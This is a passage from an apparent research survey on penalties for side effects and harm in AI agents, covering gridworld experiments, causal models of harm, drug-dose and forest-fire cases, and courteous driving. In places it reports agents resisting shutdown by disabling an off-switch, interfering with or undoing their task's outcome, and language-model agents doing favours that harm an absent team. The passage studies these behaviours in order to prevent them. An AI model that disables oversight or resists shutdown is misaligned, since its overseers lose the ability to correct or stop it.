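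Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is good when the agent undoes a by-product of its task, as when it closes the door, and bad when it undoes the point of the task, as when it puts the vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it goes on earning rewards after finishing its task. They suggest using a causal graph of the task to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from all other effects. This works only for tasks with a definite goal.

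### The Sushi and Vase experiments

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves time to put the vase back.

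The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration that fell to zero over the first 9,000, and the team averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The team also scored whether the agents behaved as the designers wanted, but the agents never saw this score. After scaling, a score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means interference in Sushi or offsetting in Vase.

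Without any penalty, agents scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. They had no reason to interfere or to put the vase back, and they usually did neither. A badly chosen penalty could reduce the score to 0. In Sushi, this happened with both relative reachability and attainable utility when they used the starting-state baseline, because eating the dish makes many states unreachable and the agent could prevent this by removing the dish. In Vase, it happened with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline. The table shows which fault each combination produced.

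| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Neither | Offsetting | Neither |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interference | Offsetting | Neither |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Interference | Neither | Neither |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Interference | Offsetting | Neither |
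| Attainable utility, truncated | Interference | Offsetting at times | Neither |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Interference | Offsetting | Neither |

Every measure avoided both faults with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted, truncated relative reachability also avoided them with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible. Doing so makes no states unreachable, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

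Unreachability looks good in this table partly by accident. In Sushi the starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and cannot influence its choices. In a third gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or sideways along a slightly longer route. Both moves are irreversible, so unreachability penalised them equally and scored 0 with every baseline. The other two measures scored close to 1.

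These scores are best cases, because the team tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and gridworld and kept the one that did best on the hidden score. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op. A designer who does not know the right behaviour in advance cannot tune β this way and does not have such a model.

The right behaviour in Sushi is to leave the belt alone so that the person can eat, but the same penalty would also favour leaving it alone if it were carrying a child towards a machine. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, which comes close to this case, a pallet slides towards a worker and the agent fails the test if it stops the pallet. They intended the test to show that robots should not interfere with work already under way, but the penalty does not depend on whether the pallet is a delivery or a danger.

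### Penalising losses or every change

The difference between truncated and absolute deviation matters most when the agent can help someone. In the trailer example, pulling out makes the cyclist 1 unit worse off and each pedestrian 1 unit better off. An absolute measure counts all three changes, so pulling out scores −1 − 3β, and the car stays put once β exceeds 1/3, rather than 1 as under the truncated measure.

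More generally, a car that causes m units of harm to prevent n scores −m − β(m + n), compared with −n for staying. For β below 1, it acts only if n/m is greater than the asymmetry weight w = (1 + β)/(1 − β). At β = 1/2, w is 3, whereas the truncated measure gives 1.5. Once β reaches 1, the car has no reason to help even if it could block the trailer without hurting anyone, because the penalty for changing the pedestrians' fate is at least as large as the harm they avoid. The truncated measure does not penalize a harmless rescue at any β.

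Turner and colleagues penalised improvements because they were thinking about off-switches. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that disables the switch has far more options than it has in the baseline. A truncated measure counts this as no loss, so it doesn't discourage the agent, while an absolute measure counts it as a large change.

Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld where the agent can disable an off-switch to reach its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using the truncated versions of relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and those using the absolute versions did not. The team acknowledged that penalising every change can also hinder desirable ones. A designer must therefore choose between an agent that is easier to switch off and one that is more willing to help, unless the measure distinguishes the two kinds of gain.

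### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built their penalty, attainable utility preservation, for a designer who expects to get the reward function wrong. If the agent breaks expensive equipment before anyone notices the error, correcting the reward will not repair the damage. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that the right one is among them or resembles them. For each auxiliary reward function i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of that type the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The penalised reward is:

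R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

λ plays the part of β. The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, a precaution that the plain sum of two moral tables lacked.

The team generated the auxiliary functions at random, usually 30 of them, and tested the agents in five gridworlds, where they had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and stopping the pallet. An ordinary Q-learning agent failed the first three tests. A planning agent with the full penalty, λ = 0.67 and a perfect model of the next nine steps passed all five. It avoided the human although no reward function referred to humans. In the crate test, as few as five random functions were enough.

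Changing one design choice at a time showed what each contributed. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked the pallet. With an inaction baseline, it put the vase back, and with a truncated measure, it disabled the off-switch. The team tested relative reachability with an inaction baseline and a truncated measure, and it failed the vase and off-switch tests. They expect it would pass with the other settings, so the comparison is stronger evidence for those settings than for attainable utility itself.

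The off-switch test also shows why rollouts matter. The switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. Without rollouts, the comparison is with Qᵢ(s, no-op), the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing goal i as well as possible, which includes disabling the switch just in time. For an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately therefore adds only 1 unit of penalty before scaling. Compared with an actual shutdown, it would add 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the team's setting of γ = 0.996. The version of the agent that learned without a model, and so had no rollouts, disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less.

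With λ above 1, no agent reached the goal. Reaching it ends the episode and cuts off all the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty exceeds the reward of 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values may be very narrow, so lowering λ in fixed steps could take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

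### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives a similar example of a robot that has to move several blocks to coloured regions, one task at a time. A short-sighted planner parks a spare block in the region it needs for the next task, while a planner that counts the expected effort of later tasks puts it elsewhere with a little extra effort.

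A reward for future tasks, by itself, leads to interference. An agent in the sushi restaurant would take the dish away from the diner because it might need the sushi later. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by imagining a second agent that has followed the default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The real agent earns the extra reward only for tasks that both agents could complete, and only once the slower one has finished. If the environment has no randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

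They also define an incentive to interfere as existing when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the extra reward, and some policy earns more than the default policy. They prove that their method never creates such an incentive in an environment without randomness. Under this definition, the proof also implies that the extra reward can never make rescuing someone better than standing by. They accept that doing nothing may end badly, but hold that such outcomes "don't count as side effects of the agent's actions".

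In Sushi, agents that calculated the exact future-task reward interfered in every episode without the default policy and in none with it. Agents that approximated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the policy and 0.05 times with it. The approximation was less reliable at preventing side effects. In a puzzle where the agent collects three coins and can jam boxes against walls, agents using the approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on that puzzle, which had only three boxes.

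### The winding-road objection

All these methods work best when doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues themselves described an exception in 2019: a car driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

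The same baseline also excuses harm to people. Suppose a car approaching a bend will hit three people at a bus stop unless it steers. It can take the bend cleanly, or take it carelessly and injure one of the three. If d counts each person's losses compared with the no-op, the careless turn has a deviation of 0, because the injured person would have been hurt anyway. The penalty for her injury is therefore 1 unit rather than 1 + β, as though the car had merely failed to prevent it. The extra penalty β applies only when the car injures someone who would have escaped the crash.

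An absolute measure does worse, because taking the bend cleanly changes what happens to three people and so scores −3β. Driving into the bus stop scores −3, so the car does that whenever β is above 1.

Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway and add that it also applies to the inaction baseline. If the system takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving when the episode starts. Rollouts create another problem because they assume that the agent does nothing after its present action. An agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing. If a car steers correctly round one bend, the rollout predicts that it will fail to steer round the next.

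Krakovna and colleagues propose a better default, such as following the road. With this default, the car takes the bend in the baseline, the three people are unhurt, and the careless turn incurs the full 1 + β. But the designer now has to write a default for each kind of task, while the no-op was attractive because it required no knowledge of the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that experts may need a long time to design a safe default and may not always succeed. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before using such penalties for continuous control, where a system must keep adjusting its movements.

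A penalty measured against a lane-following default also does not penalize the harm that lane-following does. If a child runs into the road and the default is to keep to the lane at a steady speed, the child is injured in the baseline, so a car that drives on has a deviation of 0. The designer can add braking to the default, but must then decide how hard a car should brake and for whom, which amounts to describing how a reasonable driver behaves.

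Researchers disagree about whether this is the right direction. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, which need be neither safe nor effective. They use the baseline to separate what the agent causes from what it does not. If the baseline is a safe policy instead, it sets a standard, and an agent that falls short of it is penalized for the harm even if it only stayed on course.

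### Moving agents and software agents

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar comparison to continuous motion. It measures the range of accelerations that would let another person or vehicle avoid a collision, rather than counting reachable states. An agent's responsibility is the fraction of this range that it removes, compared with doing what was expected of it. In one simulated encounter, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot about 10% more options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

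The usual default in these simulations is to keep the same speed and direction, but the designer can replace it with a social norm. George and colleagues tried several norms for one walker meeting two others head-on. When the norm is to hold course, walkers who step aside get a negative score, which counts as courtesy. When the norm is to step aside, walkers who hold their course get a positive score, which counts as responsibility for limiting the others. A walker who follows the norm exactly scores 0 towards the others, whatever the result.

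Braking can also be harmful. In a simulated crossing, an agent that slowed down scored 0.1 because it stayed in the other's way for longer, while one that sped up and cleared the crossing scored −0.2. The measure shares a weakness with other comparisons of this type. When two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, the third has no way out, yet the two accelerating agents both score 0, because either one alone would have been enough to trap it. This is the problem of Franz and Hans in another form. George and colleagues used the score to analyse simulated encounters and did not train a robot with it as a penalty.

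*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for harm to others more directly, using language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team made cooperation safer, but partly because the agents cooperated less. Telling the agents about the damage worked better. When an automatic check reported errors further down the line, the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5%, and it fell to 20.7% when the check also identified which piece of code had caused the errors. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% with the error reports alone and to 87% when the reports also identified the cause.

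## Penalties for harm that the agent's choice produced: drug doses and a forest fire

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure how far an action changes the world, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off. Some researchers start instead from what the action did to a particular person. *Counterfactual harm*, by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, compares the person's actual outcome with the outcome under a default action. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) penalises an agent when its action was an actual cause of something bad.

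### Structural causal models

Both methods rely on a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and equations. Each equation gives one variable's value in terms of the variables that directly affect it. In the trailer example, one equation might set "pedestrians hurt" to true if the trailer is rolling and the car stays. Some variables have no equation because their causes lie outside the model. They represent what the designer does not observe, such as a patient's genes, and the model gives each possible value a probability.

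To predict the effect of an action, the designer fixes the action's value and recalculates everything that depends on it. The designer can work out what would have happened otherwise by first inferring the unobserved variables from the actual events, then replacing the action with the default and recalculating the outcome with those variables unchanged. The result therefore concerns the same patient with the same genes, whereas a clinical trial compares different groups of patients.

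### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Treatment 1 also has a recovery rate of 80%, because half of the patients it does not cure recover without help.

The causal model has three independent unobserved variables: whether the patient would survive untreated (50%), is resistant to treatment 1 (40%) or is allergic to treatment 2 (20%). For 100 patients, it gives these results:

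| Patient without treatment | Result of treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive | Survives | 50 | 40 |
| Would survive | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Would die | Survives | 30 | 40 |
| Would die | Dies | 20 | 10 |

The counterfactual harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, averaged over the possibilities that fit what actually happened:

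h = Σ P(outcome y* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is a possible outcome under the default, and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The "max" leaves out cases in which the default would have been worse. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4.

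Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default action, always equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them because it will accept any extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit.

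To change this, they replace U with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 at any λ above 0. U already includes each harm once, so caused harm has a total weight of 1 + λ and unprevented harm has a weight of 1. The asymmetry weight w is therefore 1 + λ. The agent will still accept some harm for a large enough gain. If only 16% of patients were allergic to treatment 2, its recovery rate would be 84% and its expected harm 0.08, and the agent would choose treatment 2 whenever λ was below 0.5.

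The definition leaves out some deaths that most people would blame on the drug. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every 100, but the disease would have killed 10 of them anyway, so only the other 10 count as harmed.

### Why a penalty on outcomes is not enough

A designer could try to avoid causal models by deducting extra points for deaths after treatment 2. This works for the patients above but can fail if the system moves to another population. Suppose that, in the new population, treatment 2 kills only people who would have died anyway, while the 20 deaths after treatment 1 are all among people who would have survived untreated. The recovery rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug, so the records would look the same. The agent would still choose treatment 1, which now has an expected harm of 0.2, compared with 0 for treatment 2.

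Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including a reward learned from human feedback. If the default and at least two other actions have overlapping ranges of utility, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful policy, meaning that another choice would have had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent after the change does not help, because the new data can be the same whichever action is the harmful one.

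The theorem shows that such changes exist but does not show that they are common. Maximising V avoids needless harm in every environment, but only if the agent has the correct causal model of each one.

### Drug doses

To test the penalty on real data, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. An earlier meta-analysis had fitted the model to results from randomised trials. It predicts how much a patient's score on a standard symptom scale improves at a dose of a milligrams per day:

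improvement = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + noise

The function f is a smooth curve that rises with the dose. The averages of θ₁ and θ₂ are 0.937 and −1.156, so the improvement grows at first, then levels off and falls. Both θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random, and the variation in the drug's effect increases with the dose. The default is a dose of zero, and harm means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug.

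The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg per day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose can halve the expected harm while giving up only 0.2% of the improvement, or cut the harm by 90% while giving up 2%. Near 19.3 mg, increasing the dose adds very little improvement but raises the harm by a large proportion.

The harm is small in absolute terms. At 19.3 mg, the published parameters give an average improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Even at λ = 100, the penalty is only about half a point, so it lowers the dose by only 2 mg. The 90% reduction requires a dose of about 16.3 mg, somewhat lower than 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues think a large λ is appropriate here because medicines need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

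These figures do not cover side effects such as weight gain, since the symptom score is the only outcome in the model. The calculation also assumes that the noise in a patient's score is the same with and without the drug, and so cancels out. No trial can check this assumption. If the drug changed the noise unpredictably, more patients would end up worse off with it than without it, and the expected harm would be larger.

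### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Investors often limit losses by penalising variance, which measures how widely the results spread. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show that this differs from penalising harm. Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any K up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. The default is to leave the investment alone.

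An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance. It never chooses the clever trade, even though that trade always makes Alice $10 better off. At λ = 0.004, for example, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, where the 40 is the penalty for the market's ups and downs. Cancelling scores 80, and the best multiple of the investment scores 62.5. The assistant therefore cancels an investment Alice wanted to keep, to avoid a risk the assistant did not create.

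A harm-averse assistant penalises only losses compared with the default. The clever trade has no such losses, so it scores 110 at every λ. Multiplying the investment by K enlarges the losses that Alice would have had anyway, so its expected harm is about $8.33 × (K − 1), or $158 at K = 20. The assistant chooses K = 20 until λ passes about 12, then switches to the clever trade. It never cancels the investment. An assistant that counts a loss it caused as ten times worse than a market loss will therefore still risk Alice's money if the expected gain is large enough.

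### How the default decides what counts as harm

The definition covers one person at a time, so in the trailer example a designer has to calculate the harm to each person separately. If U were the total for all three people, pulling out would raise it from −2 to −1 and count as harmless. With separate calculations, pulling out makes the cyclist 1 unit worse off than if the car had stayed, and the pedestrians' gains do not cancel this. The table gives V for each choice under each default.

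| Default | Choice | Units of harm suffered | Units worse than under the default | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Stay | Pull out | 1 | 1 (cyclist) | −1 − λ |
| Pull out | Stay | 2 | 2 (pedestrians) | −2 − 2λ |
| Pull out | Pull out | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The asymmetry weight gave these same scores earlier, with w = 1 + λ. An omission is therefore harmful under this definition whenever the default would have prevented the injury.

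Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and treat it as part of the question, just as a drug trial has to specify what the drug is compared with. Their appendices work through several cases with the two treatments. In each case below, the patient has died, and the last column follows from their causal model.

| Case | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
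| A doctor withholds treatment 1, which the guidelines require | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A passing bystander with no duty of care gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gives treatment 2, as the guidelines require | No treatment | 0.5 |

The doctor who withholds treatment and the bystander do the same thing with the same result, but only the doctor harms the patient, because only the doctor has a duty to treat. The designer has to know about that duty before choosing the default. Yet the default is not always what duty requires. In the last case the guidelines call for treatment 2, but Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default because they take the question to be about the harm the drug itself did. A person can choose the default by considering why someone is asking, but a designer has to choose it in advance for every situation the system might meet.

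They also suggest using the penalty in reinforcement learning, for example to plan a long course of treatment for depression with standard care as the default. The agent would subtract λh from the reward at each step. But their formula for h compares only that step's rewards. If a drug lifts a patient's mood this month and causes a relapse next month, the agent receives no penalty for prescribing it. When the relapse comes, standard care is also assessed from the state the drug has already damaged, so the relapse counts as harm only if standard care could still have prevented it. Inaction rollouts were a response to this problem of delayed effects.

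### The camper and the pyromaniac

Herlau tested a different penalty on a case with two possible causes. Albert is camping in a dry forest and wants to make a fire. He can camp at a safe site or at an unsafe one that is easier to reach, but a fire at the unsafe site will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does. The reward is 10 for camping safely, 20 for camping unsafely and −100 if the forest burns.

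| Choice | Reward for camping | Reward for the fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not camp | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Camp safely | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Camp unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 |

An ordinary learning agent camps unsafely because the forest is lost in any case and the unsafe site earns 10 more.

A penalty for counterfactual harm does not change this. If the default is not to camp, the forest burns under the default too, so nobody is worse off because of Albert's fire. The harm is 0, and V is higher for the unsafe site at every λ. Making safe camping the default gives the same result. The harm would be above 0 only if the utility also depended on when the forest burned, since Albert's fire may destroy it sooner.

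Herlau instead asks whether unsafe camping was an actual cause of the fire, using a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. The original event must also still be enough to produce the outcome under that setting.
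- No part of the event would meet these conditions by itself.

With the pyromaniac active, the forest burns whether or not Albert camps unsafely. Under the definition's second condition, the modeller may suppose that the pyromaniac does nothing, and the fire then depends on Albert. Unsafe camping is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning, so is the pyromaniac's action.

### Blame as a matter of timing

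An agent should not pay for every actual cause of a fire, because some of those causes are other people's actions. Herlau therefore multiplies the penalty of −100 by a blame factor between 0 and 1. The system calculates this factor for each actual cause and uses the largest one. In simplified form, it is:

blame = 1 − (expected steps until the event, given the agent's action) / (expected steps if the agent delays the event as long as it can)

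If the agent could delay an event for 50 steps but causes it in 1, its blame is 0.98. If nothing the agent does affects the timing, its blame is 0. Herlau measures time rather than probability because a fire at the unsafe site ends the episode before the pyromaniac can act, so under a probability measure, camping unsafely would appear to prevent the pyromaniac's crime.

The system also stores the longest delay that was possible earlier in the episode. An agent that makes a disastrous choice therefore remains to blame even if it then acts as well as it can. The stored value resets if the agent returns to a safe state, so a driver who is usually reckless is not to blame for an accident on a day of careful driving.

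The agent learns these expected times by trial and error, alongside ordinary Q-learning. In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of starting a fire at each step. Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind and tested each on 100 episodes. The table gives their average total scores under the original rewards, along with the blame factors that Herlau's agents learned.

| | Actions always work | Actions work 70% of the time |
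|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, average total | −80.0 | −82.3 |
| Herlau's agent, average total | −90.0 | −90.6 |
| Blame if the pyromaniac starts the fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Blame for unsafe camping | 0.989 | 0.741 |

(The paper's text describes 70% as the chance that an action fails, but its results make sense only if it is the chance that the action works.)

The ordinary agents learned to camp unsafely, while Herlau's learned to camp safely. With the blame factors from the first column, unsafe camping earns 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The agent receives almost no penalty for the pyromaniac's fire, so w is close to 500 in this example.

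That ratio depends on the agent having no way to stop the pyromaniac. Suppose the agent could phone a ranger and delay the arson from an expected 10 steps to 100. The formula compares the agent's action with the most effective delay available, so an agent that did not phone would have a blame factor of 1 − 10/100 = 0.9 for the pyromaniac's fire. Failing to prevent the fire would be penalized almost as heavily as starting one. Herlau states that an agent is to blame only for what it causes, but the formula assigns no blame only for harm that the agent could not have delayed. He did not test a case in which the agent could intervene.

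The experiment is also an easier test of actual causation than it seems from the story. An episode ends when the forest burns, so the causal model normally records only one person starting a fire. If Albert's fire came first, the pyromaniac's variable still has its starting value of "no fire". Albert would also count as responsible under a simple test of whether, given that record, the forest would have burned without his fire.

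### A crash into a safety fence

*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, combines actual causation with a comparison of how well off people are. It replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below this level and some alternative event would have caused a better one. The alternative counts if it would lead to the better outcome with some other variables held at their actual values, even if it would not do so otherwise.

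In the self-driving car example from Beckers and colleagues, introduced earlier, the car crashes into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, has a utility of 0.5 after this crash. He would have had 0 after hitting the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped injury. Suppose the car could only swerve or do nothing. Doing nothing would have left Bob worse off, so his counterfactual harm is 0 if doing nothing is the default action. Beckers and colleagues, however, can hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. Doing nothing would then have left him unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury, and it harmed him if the default utility is 1.

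A further category, strict harm, excludes cases where the alternative would really have led to something worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that swerving harmed Bob but was justified, because the harm was not strict. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he could have steered around the obstacle. The manufacturer had assumed a driver needs 10 seconds to react, and the crash was 8 seconds away. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which options the car had and what each would have led to, but it does not settle the dispute.

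Beckers and colleagues use a stricter version of actual causation than Herlau does, because it lets the modeller hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. This changes whether Albert's fire counts as a cause of the forest's destruction. If Albert and the pyromaniac both start fires, the pyromaniac's fire stays in place when the modeller removes Albert's, and the forest still burns. Albert's fire is then only part of the cause, which is the two fires together. If Albert's fire destroys the forest before the pyromaniac can act, the modeller can hold the pyromaniac's inaction fixed, and Albert's fire is a cause by itself. The same reasoning makes Franz a cause of his victim's death while Hans merely stands ready. A designer who uses this version has to decide whether to penalise an agent for being part of a cause.

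Beckers and colleagues give a similar example, in which a military drone can bomb one of two camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone cannot tell which is which. If only what happens to the refugees counts, bombing either camp cannot make the outcome worse, because they will all die if the drone does nothing. The drone bombs the refugees. If harm is measured by comparison with doing nothing, the drone did no harm, even though it killed them.

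### Default actions or default utilities

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default can never be counted as harming anyone. Suppose the default is to prescribe according to the guidelines. A doctor who does this and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but the measured harm is 0 because the prescription is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that to find out what the drug did, one should compare it with no treatment.

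People can disagree about what the default utility should be. If nobody tips a waiter, he is harmed in the United States but not in a country where waiters do not expect tips. Beckers and colleagues also describe a system that overlooks an operable brain tumour, so the patient dies without surgery. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so only outcomes possible under the policy of using it are relevant. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition can express both positions.

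The default utility causes a more serious problem for a designer who wants to separate caused harm from unprevented harm. If the default in the trailer example is that the pedestrians are unhurt, staying leaves them below that level, while pulling out would have kept them at it. Staying therefore counts as harming them, just as pulling out counts as harming the cyclist. Lowering the pedestrians' default to "injured" would excuse the car, but it would also excuse anyone who had deliberately set the trailer rolling. A default utility is set for the person who might be hurt, so it cannot distinguish between two agents who contribute to the same injury in different ways.

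Richens and colleagues make a related criticism with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to him, but one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. On the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we instead compare the outcome with what would actually have happened had the officer tried, the officer did no harm, because the first sharpshooter would have shot the soldier.

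Richens and colleagues hold facts fixed by using path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen routes through the causal model. They use two cases to argue that no single choice of routes is always right. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots Bob painlessly because she cannot otherwise stop a captor from torturing him to death. The two cases have the same causal model, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore ignore her effect on the other thief in the first case and include her effect on the torturer in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom to choose routes lets a modeller tailor the result.

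The methods also differ in how easily a computer can apply them. Checking for actual causes requires searching through possible alternatives and combinations of facts to hold fixed, which becomes impractical as models grow. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that the search is infeasible even for the aripiprazole model, because a dose can take any value in a range.

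### Judging harm without the causal model

All of these penalties require a correct causal model. Herlau supplies the model's structure and the rules that link it to the agent's situation, so the agent only has to learn which events it can influence. Richens and colleagues assume that the designer knows every equation and that no unobserved factor affects both the action and the outcome.

Without the equations, trial data give only a range for the harm. A trial of the two drugs would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug. Of the 20% of patients who die after taking a drug, anywhere from none to all could have died because of it, so each drug's expected harm is between 0 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues suggest using the top of the range in place of h, which guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as the designer intended. But both drugs then receive the same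 penalty, so the agent can no longer tell them apart.

An outside observer has the same difficulty in judging an agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, considers an agent that chooses actions using an internal causal model. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results, but not the model. Even if the agent predicts the results of every action correctly and always maximises expected utility, the observer can work out only a range for the harm that its choices cause according to its model. The printed formula for this range seems to contain a mistake, because it gives 0.3 to 0.5 for both treatments, although their expected harms are 0 and 0.1. Replacing the chosen action's recovery rate with its death rate gives 0 to 0.2, the same range as the trial data.

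An agent that gives treatment 2 may therefore have a model in which the drug harms nobody, or one in which it kills 20 of every 100 patients and all 20 would have survived without it. In the second model, the drug causes every death after treatment. The observer can be sure that the agent's model predicts some harm only when the action makes people worse off on average. If survival fell from 50% without treatment to 30% with it, the expected harm would be at least 0.2.

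## A courtesy cost for a car that merges in front of a human driver

When a car cuts in and makes another driver brake, that driver is slightly worse off than if the car had behaved differently. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) adds this loss to a self-driving car's cost function. Earlier planners predicted what people would do and stayed out of their way, so the cars drove timidly. Newer planners also predict how people will react to the car, so one that minimises only the car's own cost will cut in whenever that saves time and it predicts that the human will brake.

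### The courtesy term

The courteous car minimises

C_self + λc × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's own cost, which rises when the car is too close to others, drives at the wrong speed, moves jerkily or is far from its goal. C_H is the human driver's cost for the same things, given what the car does. C_alt is the lowest cost the human driver could have had in some alternative world. λc sets how much courtesy matters, and at λc = 0 the car minimizes only its own cost.

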